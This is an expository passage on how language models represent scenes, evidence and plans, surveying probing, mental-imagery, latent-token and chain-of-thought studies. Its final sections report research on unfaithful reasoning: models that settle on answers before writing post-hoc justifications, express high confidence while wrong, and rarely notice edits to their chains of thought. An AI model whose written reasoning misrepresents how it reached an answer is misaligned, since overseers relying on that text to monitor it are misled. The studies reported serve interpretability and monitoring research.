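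An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, used three types of problems whose answers the text doesn't state. In the first type, the model had to combine relations, for example to work out where A is relative to C when A is left of B and B is above C. In the second, it had to rotate or reflect a layout or take another viewpoint. In the third, it had to follow a series of movement commands and give the final position. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single token, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. The table shows the English results for two instruction-tuned models.

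| | Combining relations | Changing orientation | Following movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: variation explained by a linear probe | 37% | none | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: correct answers | 49% | 28% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B: variation explained by a linear probe | 38% | none | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B: correct answers | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The probes found about as much spatial information in Llama as in Qwen, yet Llama almost never answered correctly. On the orientation questions, it scored far below the roughly 25% that guessing seems to give, so it may have failed to answer in the required format. If so, its low score is little evidence that it has spatial information but doesn't use it.

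Qwen followed movements fairly well, although the probe's estimate of each coordinate was off by nearly two units on average. On orientation, it did little better than guessing, and the probe found nothing. A model can handle simple movements by adding them up, without keeping a position after each command, but rotating a layout changes every relation in it at once.

An and colleagues found that spatial information was strongest in the middle layers and dropped sharply towards the last. Intervening on it could change the output, but they describe the representations as short-lived, different for each type of task and only weakly connected to the answer. The drop in the last layers is not strong evidence for this description by itself, because those layers mainly prepare the next token and attention still gives later tokens access to the middle layers.

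### Which item has which role

A hidden state could contain "lamp", "table" and "on" without showing which object is on which. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes the same point with numbers: if a model just adds up vectors for the items in a list, it cannot tell 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. One solution from cognitive science is the *tensor product representation*. It gives each item, or *filler*, a vector $f$, and each position, or *role*, a vector $r$. It then multiplies every filler by its role and adds up the results:

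$$M = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Suppose the lamp is $(1,0)$ and the table is $(0,1)$, while the role "on top" is $(1,0)$ and "underneath" is $(0,1)$. The two possible arrangements then give different matrices:

$$\text{lamp on table: } \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{table on lamp: } \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a matrix by the vector for "on top" gives its first column, which is the lamp in the first case and the table in the second. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) applies the same scheme to an Othello board, with the 64 squares as roles and "empty", "current player" and "opponent" as fillers, and recovers the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's hidden states.

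McCoy, Soulos and colleagues looked for this structure in seven language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the model's hidden state at the full stop. They then replaced that state with one computed from the formula, using learned vectors for the fillers and roles and a final linear transformation. The network still reconstructed every simple sentence correctly, so it could distinguish "The photographer called the teacher" from "The teacher called the photographer".

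This shows that the structure is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS-20B's own hidden states for the varying part of the input at every layer. The model performed much the same as before on tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The researchers could also edit single relations. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

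That edit resembles moving one object in a scene and leaving the rest in place, but in these experiments the relations are already in the text. For longer sentences, McCoy and colleagues found that a word's distance from both ends of the sentence described the hidden states at the full stop better than the word's grammatical role did. Those states seem to record mainly word order, which is closer to a copy of the sentence than to a scene.

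Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space, the small part of the hidden state that the J-lens reads, contains relations such as who acted on whom. Their sentences paired people such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the word order and grammar so that position alone didn't reveal the answer. In three open models, linear probes on the full hidden state at the end of the sentence identified who had acted on whom with about 98% accuracy. Probes on the J-space were only 57 to 59% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. This was slightly worse than probes on a random part of the state of the same size. The J-lens can therefore miss a relation that the rest of the hidden state contains.

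The high figure for the full state calls for some caution because probes trained on some pairs of people did worse than chance on a new pair at the same token. They had therefore not found a general representation of "the one who acts". The J-space may also matter more than the probes suggest. Removing its strongest directions at the token for one of the people reduced Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The two other models showed no clear drop.

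### An estimate that changes with the evidence

A model may also have to improve an estimate as evidence arrives. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread. The hidden states for different averages lay along a smooth curve.

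Because the path is curved, steering in a straight line distorts the predicted spread. The researchers took states for an average of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predicted average reached 500, the predicted spread was much too wide. Following the curve kept the spread close to its correct value of 100. In other steering experiments, too, a straight push may damage a representation that researchers only meant to change.

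In another test, the average switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted average quickly moved to the new value. Its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. This looks like a belief that becomes uncertain and then settles, but rereading the list with more weight on recent numbers would have a similar effect. If a share $q$ of that weight falls on numbers after the switch, the average and spread are

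$$\mu = 300 + 400q, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{100^2 + 400^2\, q(1-q)}.$$

At $q = 0.95$, the average is already 680, but the spread is still 133. So the average recovers first even if the model keeps no running estimate. The model can't be weighting the whole list equally, because 100 new numbers would then move the average only to 336.

### The same answer with a different future

A state that a model can revise properly has to contain the weight of evidence behind an estimate as well as the estimate itself. Two people may both think a coin is fair, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing 20 in 40. With a standard starting assumption, someone who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses should put the chance of heads next time at $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is 0.5 for both people. After another head, the first person's estimate should rise to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.51.

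Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model either a written record of 64 coin tosses or a summary with the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so they should have the same weight. In six of the models, they picked cases where the record and the summary led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses to both.

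In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B changed both by the same amount, and it also weighted them very differently when the question was worded differently. Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the influence of 20 to 53 new ones when written as a record, and of 9 to 151 when written as a summary. Larger models' figures were no closer to 64. But when three of the models first wrote out their reasoning, including the counts, the 64 tosses had the influence of 58 to 67 new ones in both forms.

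Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and recover the weight of that evidence by rereading the text, which is regeneration. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the record. The model had computed its states for the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so a running estimate could have survived in those states. Only 34% of the record's effect on the answer and 29% of its weight remained, not much more than the 25% of the record that was still visible.

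Without changing the text, the researchers also changed the models' estimate of how often a coin lands heads. At the end of a record of tosses, they added the difference between the hidden states for coins that land heads 75% and 25% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the changed estimate lasted through a passage about a library and affected the answer. After 16 more tosses, however, at most 12% of the inserted change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with over 40% for an estimate from a real record. The models mostly did not build their next estimate on the altered state.

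In Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, the change lasted. When the researchers made it at the last 16 positions of the record, 40% of it remained after 16 new tosses, compared with 29% for a real record. This may be because three-quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent state instead of attention to earlier tokens, so new evidence can update what is already stored. But Qwen3.8-27B is the only model of this type in the steering tests, and it also differs from the other two in size and age.

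## Building and changing an imagined picture

Tests with boards and described scenes show whether a model represents an arrangement, but they rarely require it to build a new shape in stages and then recognise the result. Psychologists have a task that requires both, in which a person imagines a simple shape, changes it, adds to it, and says what it looks like. Each step applies to the result of the previous one, and the instructions never name the answer.

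Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published the classic version in 1989. One of their items has three steps:

1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Rotate it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J to the middle of the bottom.

An upright D has its straight edge on the left and its curve on the right. The rotation moves the curve to the top and the straight edge to the bottom, which makes a dome. The J then hangs from the middle of the flat edge like a handle, and the result looks like an umbrella. Someone who forgot the rotation would picture a J under an upright D, which doesn't resemble any familiar object.

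### Sixty shapes made of letters

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 such items to language models and 100 people. Twelve items came from the 1989 study and 48 were new. In one new item, two lowercase o's touch side by side, with a third o on top in the centre and a v underneath. Good answers include ice cream, balloons and a bunch of flowers.

Each person did 15 items and was not allowed to draw. The instructions were recorded so that the look of printed letters wouldn't influence the answers. Because an item could have several good answers, 376 other people rated how well each answer described a drawing of the intended shape, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b next to a d, so the researchers averaged the ratings with their own.

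| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales conclude that the top four models beat people. Three of those leads pass the stricter significance threshold they set to account for 18 comparisons, but plain o3's does not. The newest model they tested dates from November 2025, so current models may well score higher.

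Recall is a poor explanation of the results, even though the models could have seen the 12 published items in training. The new items include some very odd ones, such as a computer mouse made from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D. No model solved all 12 published items. o3 also scored a full point higher than GPT-4.1, although the two have the same knowledge cutoff and may share training data.

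Lucky guesses based on the parts alone are harder to rule out. A model might associate a curve and a hook with an umbrella without working out where either one goes. One check would be to keep the same letters but change their arrangement, for example by putting the J on top of the dome. A model that had built the shape should then stop answering "umbrella".

### Pictures or sentences

Psychologists have long disagreed about the form mental images take in such tasks. Stephen Kosslyn argued that they are like pictures, with a layout that matches the object's, while Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they are closer to sentences listing facts about the object. A person can arrive at the umbrella using either kind of representation.

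In a picture-like format, the D might be a pattern of points on a grid centred on (0, 0). Rotating it 90 degrees to the left moves every point according to the rule

$$(x, y) \to (-y, x).$$

The outermost point of the curve moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the top. The ends of the straight edge move from (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so the edge now runs along the bottom. Adding the points of the J below it completes the outline.

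A sentence-like representation might start with "straight edge on the left, curve on the right". Turning the shape left means replacing "right" with "top" and "left" with "bottom", which gives "curve on top, straight edge at the bottom". The third step adds "hook below the middle of the straight edge". Anyone who knows that umbrellas have domed tops and hooked handles can get the answer from this description without picturing anything.

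By 2015, most researchers had accepted that most people's imagery is mainly picture-like, and Kosslyn considered the debate over. McCarty and Morales think their results reopen it, because language models work mainly with words. They also point to people with aphantasia, who report no mental images but do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks. Only one of the 100 participants in their study had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, and that person came fifth. Across the group, vividness did not predict performance.

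The models' correct answers don't show which format the models use. Many of the models were trained on images as well as text, so they may know from pictures what a rotated D looks like. McCarty and Morales doubt that the models use internal pictures, partly because image generators often fail to combine parts correctly. But a model might represent a layout well and still draw it badly. It might also represent where the parts are without representing how they look. Some researchers think people with aphantasia do this, because brain injuries can remove conscious imagery while leaving spatial reasoning intact.

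### In the hidden states or in the reasoning

The answers also don't show whether a model built the shape in its hidden states or in the reasoning it wrote before answering. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high. It scored well below the human average at the lowest setting and above it only at the top two, so its advantage over people depends on written reasoning.

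With enough room to reason in text, the model can write that the D is now a dome, read this back, and attach the J to the dome. That would be a written plan, not an internal sketch. Still, something in the hidden states has to turn "D, rotated left" into "dome" before the model can write the word. The longer reasoning may also help by giving the model more computation or letting it compare several answers.

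Even if a model answered without writing out any reasoning, that would not show that it had revised a shape, because it could combine all three instructions at the end. An experimenter could test for revision by replacing the model's hidden states for the rotated D with those for another shape before it reads about the J, then checking whether the answer fits the new shape. McCarty and Morales measured only the answers, and the models that scored best in their study are closed, so outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on them.

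### More steps, fewer solutions

The puzzles of Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, start from an image instead of a description. There are five kinds:

- choosing the pieces that exactly fill an outline;
- folding a hinged chain of shapes into an outline;
- working out where the holes are when a folded and punched sheet of paper is opened;
- getting a red car out of a crowded car park;
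- restoring a picture by sliding its tiles.

Each kind has five levels, from one step to five, with 30 puzzles per level. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, but accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and at five steps every model was at or below chance.

A decline like this doesn't prove that models lose track of the picture, because a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, will get all five right only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time. Most of the models also had trouble with one-step puzzles, before any picture needed updating. Apart from Gemini 3 Pro, they did not reliably beat chance on these puzzles except when choosing pieces to fill an outline.

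People found the car park much easier. Five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the study, solved more than 60% of the five-step versions. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as these people would have with a limit of 5 to 10 seconds.

Zeller and colleagues then replaced the image of the car park with a text that gave each car's position, size, angle and direction of travel. With this text, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 performed about as well as people did with the image. The models could evidently plan the moves, so their main difficulty was extracting the scene from the image and keeping track of it.

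This may explain why more reasoning helped with the letters but not with the car park, where GPT-5.1 used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens at its high setting with little change in accuracy. A model can describe a rotated D in a few words, so it can write down each new version. The researchers placed the cars at odd angles and off any grid so that a short description would not capture the scene. The car park puzzles therefore come closer than the letters to testing whether a model can update a picture that it hasn't put into words, and the models did badly on them.

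### Drawing the steps

Drawing the scene after each move did not reliably help models that can generate images as part of their reasoning. The image-generating version of Gemini 3 Pro often did worse than the version that reasoned only in text. In the letter task, o3 scored 3.13 without images and 2.77 when it drew the shape at each step with OpenAI's image generator.

Poor drawings are only part of the problem. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the models' drawings with correct ones, accuracy at filling an outline rose well above the text-only level. For the hinged shapes and the folded paper, correct drawings only brought the image-generating models level with their text-only counterparts. On the remaining puzzles, the models still didn't reliably beat chance, so drawing better pictures would help them little there.

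The researchers also compared the moves shown in a model's drawings with the moves it proposed in text. Even at the easiest level of the car park, when a model solved a puzzle, it did so in only one of the two ways about half the time. If the text and drawings came from one internal picture of the car park, the model should mostly have solved the same puzzles both ways. Drawing errors could explain some of the mismatch, but models also did better with drawings at level 1 and better with text at level 2.

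### Latent visual tokens

A model might avoid the work and errors of drawing by reasoning directly with image-like vectors. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, built a system called Mirage to do this. At a *latent visual token*, Mirage feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. It does this four times in a row, then returns to writing text.

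Each latent token gives the model another pass through all its layers, so in principle it could revise an unwritten picture more times than its depth would otherwise allow.

Training starts with *helper images*. For a maze, the helper image is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. The model converts this image into many feature vectors, and averaging reduces them to four target vectors. In the first stage, the model learns to write the surrounding text and to produce latent tokens that point in the same directions as the targets:

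$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}$ measures the mismatch between the latent tokens and their targets, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ measures errors in predicting the text, and $\gamma$ is usually 0.1. The second stage drops $\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}$. The model produces its own latent tokens, and training adjusts them to reduce errors in the text that follows, so they no longer have to resemble an image.

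In the maze task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on written reasoning planned a correct route 47% of the time, and adding latent tokens raised this to 58%. The model did better when trained to answer directly, reaching 72%, or 76% with latent tokens. Skipping the first training stage lowered accuracy with written reasoning and latent tokens from 58% to 52%, and skipping the second lowered it to 21%.

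When fine-tuned models received the helper image, they solved nearly all the mazes, so the latent tokens would help a lot if they contained what the image shows. The main evidence about their content was a two-dimensional plot in which they lay near image vectors and away from word vectors. This suggests that the tokens are image-like, but not that they depict a particular route.

### Replacing the picture with noise

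Later experiments suggest that Mirage hardly uses the content of its latent tokens. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens with random noise, and accuracy on the maze data went from 77.0% to 76.2%. With one fixed vector in every position, it was 77.2%. Only vectors close to zero greatly reduced accuracy, to 35.5%, and these made the model repeat itself. The latent tokens were also nearly the same for different problems, so they could contain little information about any particular maze.

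Removing latent tokens can make their content seem more important than it is. *Render-of-Thought*, a related method, trains its latent tokens on images of written reasoning. *CALR* (2026) reports that removing or randomising these tokens reduced accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with tokens from a different problem reduced it only to 42%. The model needed tokens of the right kind in those positions, but they didn't have to contain information about the problem it was solving.

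Some of the benefit may come from the special tokens that mark where a latent block begins and ends. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at problems that models solved with latent tokens but not without them. For two of the three methods they tested, models in most cases still solved 78 to 100% of these problems when everything between the markers was deleted. The markers may prompt the model to examine the image more closely.

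Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, altered the latent tokens and the written reasoning in Mirage and three other models. Altering the text usually lowered the probability of the model's original answer much more than altering the latent tokens did. In Mirage, though, swapping in another problem's text lowered it only slightly more than swapping in that problem's latent tokens.

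### Reading an imagined picture and making one

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, suggest that models have little need for latent tokens on the training data. The helper images are often enlarged parts of the original image, which the model already has. In four other models with latent tokens, even supplying the correct tokens made little difference.

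The researchers trained a model on a task where the helper image adds useful information. The model sees a Tetris-like shape, A, and a rotated version of it, B. It has to apply the same rotation to a third shape, C, and choose the result from four options. The helper image shows the rotation.

| Latent tokens the model receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Computed from the correct helper image | 86% |
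| Produced by the model itself | 33% |
| Random noise | 26% |

Guessing gives 25%, and a model trained with meaningless placeholder tokens got 34%. The model had therefore learned to use an imagined rotation when given one, but not to produce its own. The latent tokens it produced were almost identical across problems.

Describing the picture in words currently seems to work better than using latent tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a model to write out what a helper image would show, it answered 85.9% of questions correctly on V\*, a test about small details in large photographs, compared with 83.3% for Monet, a model with latent tokens. When the researchers rewrote the description to lead to a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 22.5%. That drop isn't fairly comparable to the tiny effect of noise on latent tokens, because noise doesn't steer the model towards any particular answer.

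### Making the model depend on its picture

If ordinary training lets a model ignore its latent tokens, training can be changed to penalise it for doing so. Luo and colleagues run the model twice during training, once normally and once with the images and latent tokens hidden, and push the two sets of predictions apart. They use a slowly updated copy of the model to keep the normal predictions from drifting. After this training, altering the latent tokens clearly affected the answers, and average accuracy across nine tests was 13.5 points higher than the original model's. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) also reports a training method that makes answers depend more on the latent tokens. The tokens can only serve as an imagined picture if the answers depend on them, but this dependence doesn't show that the tokens depict anything.

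Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, remove the alternatives instead. Their model repeatedly updates the hidden states for the question while looking back at the image:

$$h_t = (1-\beta)\,h_{t-1} + \beta\,\tilde h_t$$

The model is designed to revise its internal state. Each new state $h_t$ keeps part of the old state and adds a newly computed one, $\tilde h_t$, in proportions set by $\beta$. The model then loses access to the image, so all its information about the picture has to come from the last state. It got 81.2% on V\*, compared with 79.6% for the original model, a difference of three questions out of 191. Retraining it without repeated access to the image lowered its score by 12 points. But the image never changes, so the model is refining its reading of a real picture, not changing an imagined one.

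The system in Magnan and Kozlowski (2026), in *The Missing Root*, does change an imagined scene, without using images at all. They extended Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with a *workspace* that stores a list of objects. Each object has five numbers for its position, rotation and size, and 32 for its outline. At every step, the model outputs a change for each object, and the workspace adds it to the stored numbers:

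$$\vec{p} \leftarrow \vec{p} + \Delta\vec{p}, \qquad \vec{z} \leftarrow \vec{z} + \Delta\vec{z}$$

Here $\vec{p}$ is the object's position, rotation and size, and $\vec{z}$ is its outline. Suppose a triangle is at (−0.6, 0) and a cup is at (0.2, 0). If the model is told to move the triangle 0.8 to the right, it should output a change of 0.8 in the triangle's horizontal position and no change in its outline. The triangle is then at (0.2, 0), inside the cup.

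A language model could reach the same answer by adding −0.6 and 0.8 from the text. To prevent this, the system hides all the earlier text before the model answers. The model then has only the question and the current workspace, so it must read the answer from the stored scene.

Magnan and Kozlowski tested the system on 200 problems that describe the relative positions of objects without coordinates. The model's layout satisfied every stated relation in all 100 problems with familiar objects and in 99 of 100 with objects left out of the spatial training. It then correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a relation that the text had not stated. When the researchers erased or randomised the workspace, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

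These problems mainly test whether the model can build a scene. In other examples, it moved and rotated objects over several steps and answered correctly, but each instruction named a single object to move. None of them tests whether the model would move a lamp along with the table it stands on. The workspace stores each object's position but not which object supports which, so the model would have to infer that the lamp moves too and output a change for both.

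The workspace keeps the scene in a separate memory rather than in the model's activations, so it is not strictly an internal sketch. Its designers also specified what the memory stores, limited it to two dimensions, and trained the model to update it. The system shows that a small language model can learn, with this much help, to maintain a scene without writing it out, but it is not evidence that ordinary models do so.

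## Plans written out in text

Magnan and Kozlowski gave a model a separate memory for its imagined scene. An ordinary model can get much of the same benefit by describing in text where everything is, reading the description back, and writing a new one after each change.

Writing out each step also gets around the depth limit, which stops the small three-layer network from following more than three moves of the table one at a time. Suppose the network writes the new position after every move. At the top layer, the hidden state contains the result of the first move, say *door*. The output matrix gives *door* a high score, and the software appends that token to the text. In the next forward pass, *door* enters at the first layer, so the network has all three layers available for the second move.

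A network with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens before its answer makes $T+1$ forward passes, so it can perform up to

$$L\,(T+1)$$

layer computations in a row. With 32 layers and 200 written tokens, that is 6,432 instead of 32. Nothing in the network limits $T$, so the number of serial steps is unlimited in principle. In practice the length of the context limits it, and so do mistakes, which accumulate over many steps.

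A written word also stays the same however much text follows. When the model processes later tokens, it can use that word from the first layer, but it can use an earlier hidden state only in layers above the one that produced it.

Planning in text has a further benefit when the question comes last. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), which studies how many written tokens different problems require, points out that a transformer processes the start of a text without knowing what comes later. A model that reads about a room before it reads the question can't tell which facts to prepare. Once it has read the question, it can gather just the relevant facts in the text it writes.

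Writing out a plan takes a full forward pass for every token, including words like "the" that add little to the plan. The model must also express each result in tokens, and each token can carry only a little information.

### Seventeen bits and 65,536 bits

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token carries at most $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has $4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$ bits, almost 3,900 times as many. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison for a smaller model and get about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a hidden state.

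These figures describe the size of the containers. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for $m$ vectors,

$$C = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B,$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of entries that can vary independently and $B$ is the number of values of each entry that the model can tell apart. If only 500 of the 4,096 entries varied independently, with eight distinguishable values each, one vector would hold 1,500 bits.

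In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much information a model can extract from one vector. They left Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a passage from it. The longest passages had 1,568 tokens. Because much of that text is predictable without the vector, the researchers measured how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the passage. The reduction was about 4,900 bits, which is 7% of the vector's nominal capacity but still equals the maximum that 290 tokens could carry.

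Even this overstates what the model can use. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that such vectors often failed when the model had to write the passage on its own, because the remaining errors fell on the first two tokens and disrupted everything after them. They then built up the passages one token at a time and required perfect reproduction. The resulting vectors held 4,400 to 4,800 bits, but when the researchers put one in front of the original passage, the model did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely at questions that required a written answer. The vector seems to make the model recite the passage more than it supplies knowledge.

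An experimenter also had to optimise each of these vectors for one passage, and models don't produce their hidden states that way. The J-space suggests a much smaller figure for unspoken ideas. If we ignore how strongly each word is active, specifying an unordered set of 25 words from the vocabulary takes about 340 bits, which is the most that 20 tokens can hold. A written plan of a few sentences could hold as much.

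The 17-bit limit also applies only to the path from the top of the network back to the bottom. When the model writes *door*, its hidden states at that position stay in the cache, and higher layers at later tokens can read whatever else they contain, such as a second choice the model did not write.

### From prompts to trained reasoning

The earliest methods set out what the model should write. Scratchpads had it work through sums line by line, and *chain-of-thought* prompting, from 2022, extended this to reasoning in ordinary sentences. *Plan-and-solve* prompting had the model write a plan before the solution. In *tree of thoughts*, a program had the model propose several next steps, rate them, and return to an earlier step when a line of reasoning looked poor. In *self-refinement*, the model wrote a draft, criticised it and wrote a new one.

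For spatial tasks, a model can also draw a grid in characters and redraw it after each move. Here is a room before and after someone moves the table (T) from below the window (W) to the door (D), with the bed (B) on the left:

```
. W W .        . W W .
B T . .        B . . T
B . . D        B . . D
```

The new grid shows the empty space under the window without a sentence describing it. But the model reads the grid as one long sequence of tokens, so to find what is below a square, it has to locate the same column in the next line.

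Current reasoning models don't need such instructions. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct final answers. This encourages whatever intermediate text leads to correct answers, including plans, checks, and changes of course that often begin with "Wait".

The leading closed models don't show their full reasoning text. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a way to get similar text by giving a model a simple extra tool that leads it to write down its intermediate reasoning. Models did about as well with the tool as with their own hidden reasoning, and far better than with no reasoning, although the text they write for the tool may differ from the hidden text. GPT-6 Astra settled on a correct approach earlier than other models and wrote out only the crucial steps, doing the elementary ones internally. If that is typical, stronger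 models do more within each forward pass and use text for the rest.

### Moving the table in writing

Suppose the instruction for the room from the first section is to move the table to the door and find a place for an armchair. A model might write this plan:

1. The table is under the window, the lamp is on the table, and the bed is against the far wall.
2. Move the table to the door. The lamp is still under the window.
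3. The lamp is in the way under the window, so put the armchair beside the bed.
4. Wait, the lamp was on the table, so it is by the door now. The space under the window is free.
5. Put the armchair under the window.

In line 4, the model corrects line 2 by combining it with line 1. This is both revision, because the new arrangement comes from the old one, and regeneration from the text, because the old arrangement is text. Revision and regeneration from the text differ only for states that the model hasn't written down.

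The line "The lamp is still under the window" remains in the context after the correction, and the model can attend to it as easily as to line 4 when it later uses the lamp's position. Line 5 also has to undo line 3, which followed from the mistake. If the model had stopped after line 4, the plan would have the lamp in the right position but the armchair in a position based on the mistake. A person could avoid the first problem by crossing out line 2, but a transformer can only add text. The safest remedy is to write out the whole arrangement again after a correction, which uses more tokens.

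Earlier text influences what models write next. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On school mathematics problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B did so on 43% of these problems and on 82% of a harder set.

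In 55 to 78% of cases, the R1 models' reasoning carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the models then gave the right answer. They may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. The researchers tested this by hiding the question while the models answered, and the pattern persisted. However, the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for the models to solve it again.

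Models rarely recover this way from their own mistakes. When the same models reasoned about the school problems without interference and reached a wrong conclusion, they still gave a correct final answer only about 5 to 11% of the time. Inserted errors are probably easier to fix because the model can already do the sum, while its own errors tend to occur on steps it can't do correctly.

A model's hidden states sometimes contain signs of an error that its written reasoning doesn't mention. In Yuan, Su and colleagues' *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden states distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right. Yuan and colleagues could not use this signal to repair the errors.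 Phan and colleagues had more success with a different direction, the average change in hidden states when a model silently recovered from an inserted error, compared with normal runs. Adding it to the hidden states made models better at finding mistakes.

Models are also poor at noticing when someone else has changed their plan. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models had only a slight ability to detect edits and had trouble identifying what had changed. They detected edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own. This suggests that models mostly accept the text as it is, without comparing it to a separate internal record of what they meant to write.

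### Answers that come before the reasoning

A written plan can be an accurate account of how a model reached its answer, or an argument for an answer it had already chosen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer in the hidden state just before the reasoning began, using five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probe was the average hidden state before a "yes" minus the average before a "no".

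On questions about anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of at least 0.98. On the plausibility of sentences about sports, it scored 0.81 to 0.96. Its scores were lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, and this was the task where written reasoning generally raised accuracy most. The models therefore seem to already have an answer to questions they find easy, and to use written reasoning to work out the harder ones.

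Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the other answer. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed to match. One model began by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then used that to judge a sentence about sports. In other cases the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But the researchers steered at every token of the reasoning and the answer, so the steering may have kept pushing the model towards the answer until it wrote it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the state *before* the reasoning controls the result.

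Written reasoning can change a model's early answer even when the model doesn't need that reasoning to answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted faulty reasoning on the anachronism task, more than half of every model's answers changed.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at many points and compared three predictions of the model's final choice:

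- a probe that combined hidden states from all the tokens so far;
- the answer the model gave when forced to choose immediately;
- the judgment of another language model that read the text and could reply that it didn't yet indicate an answer.

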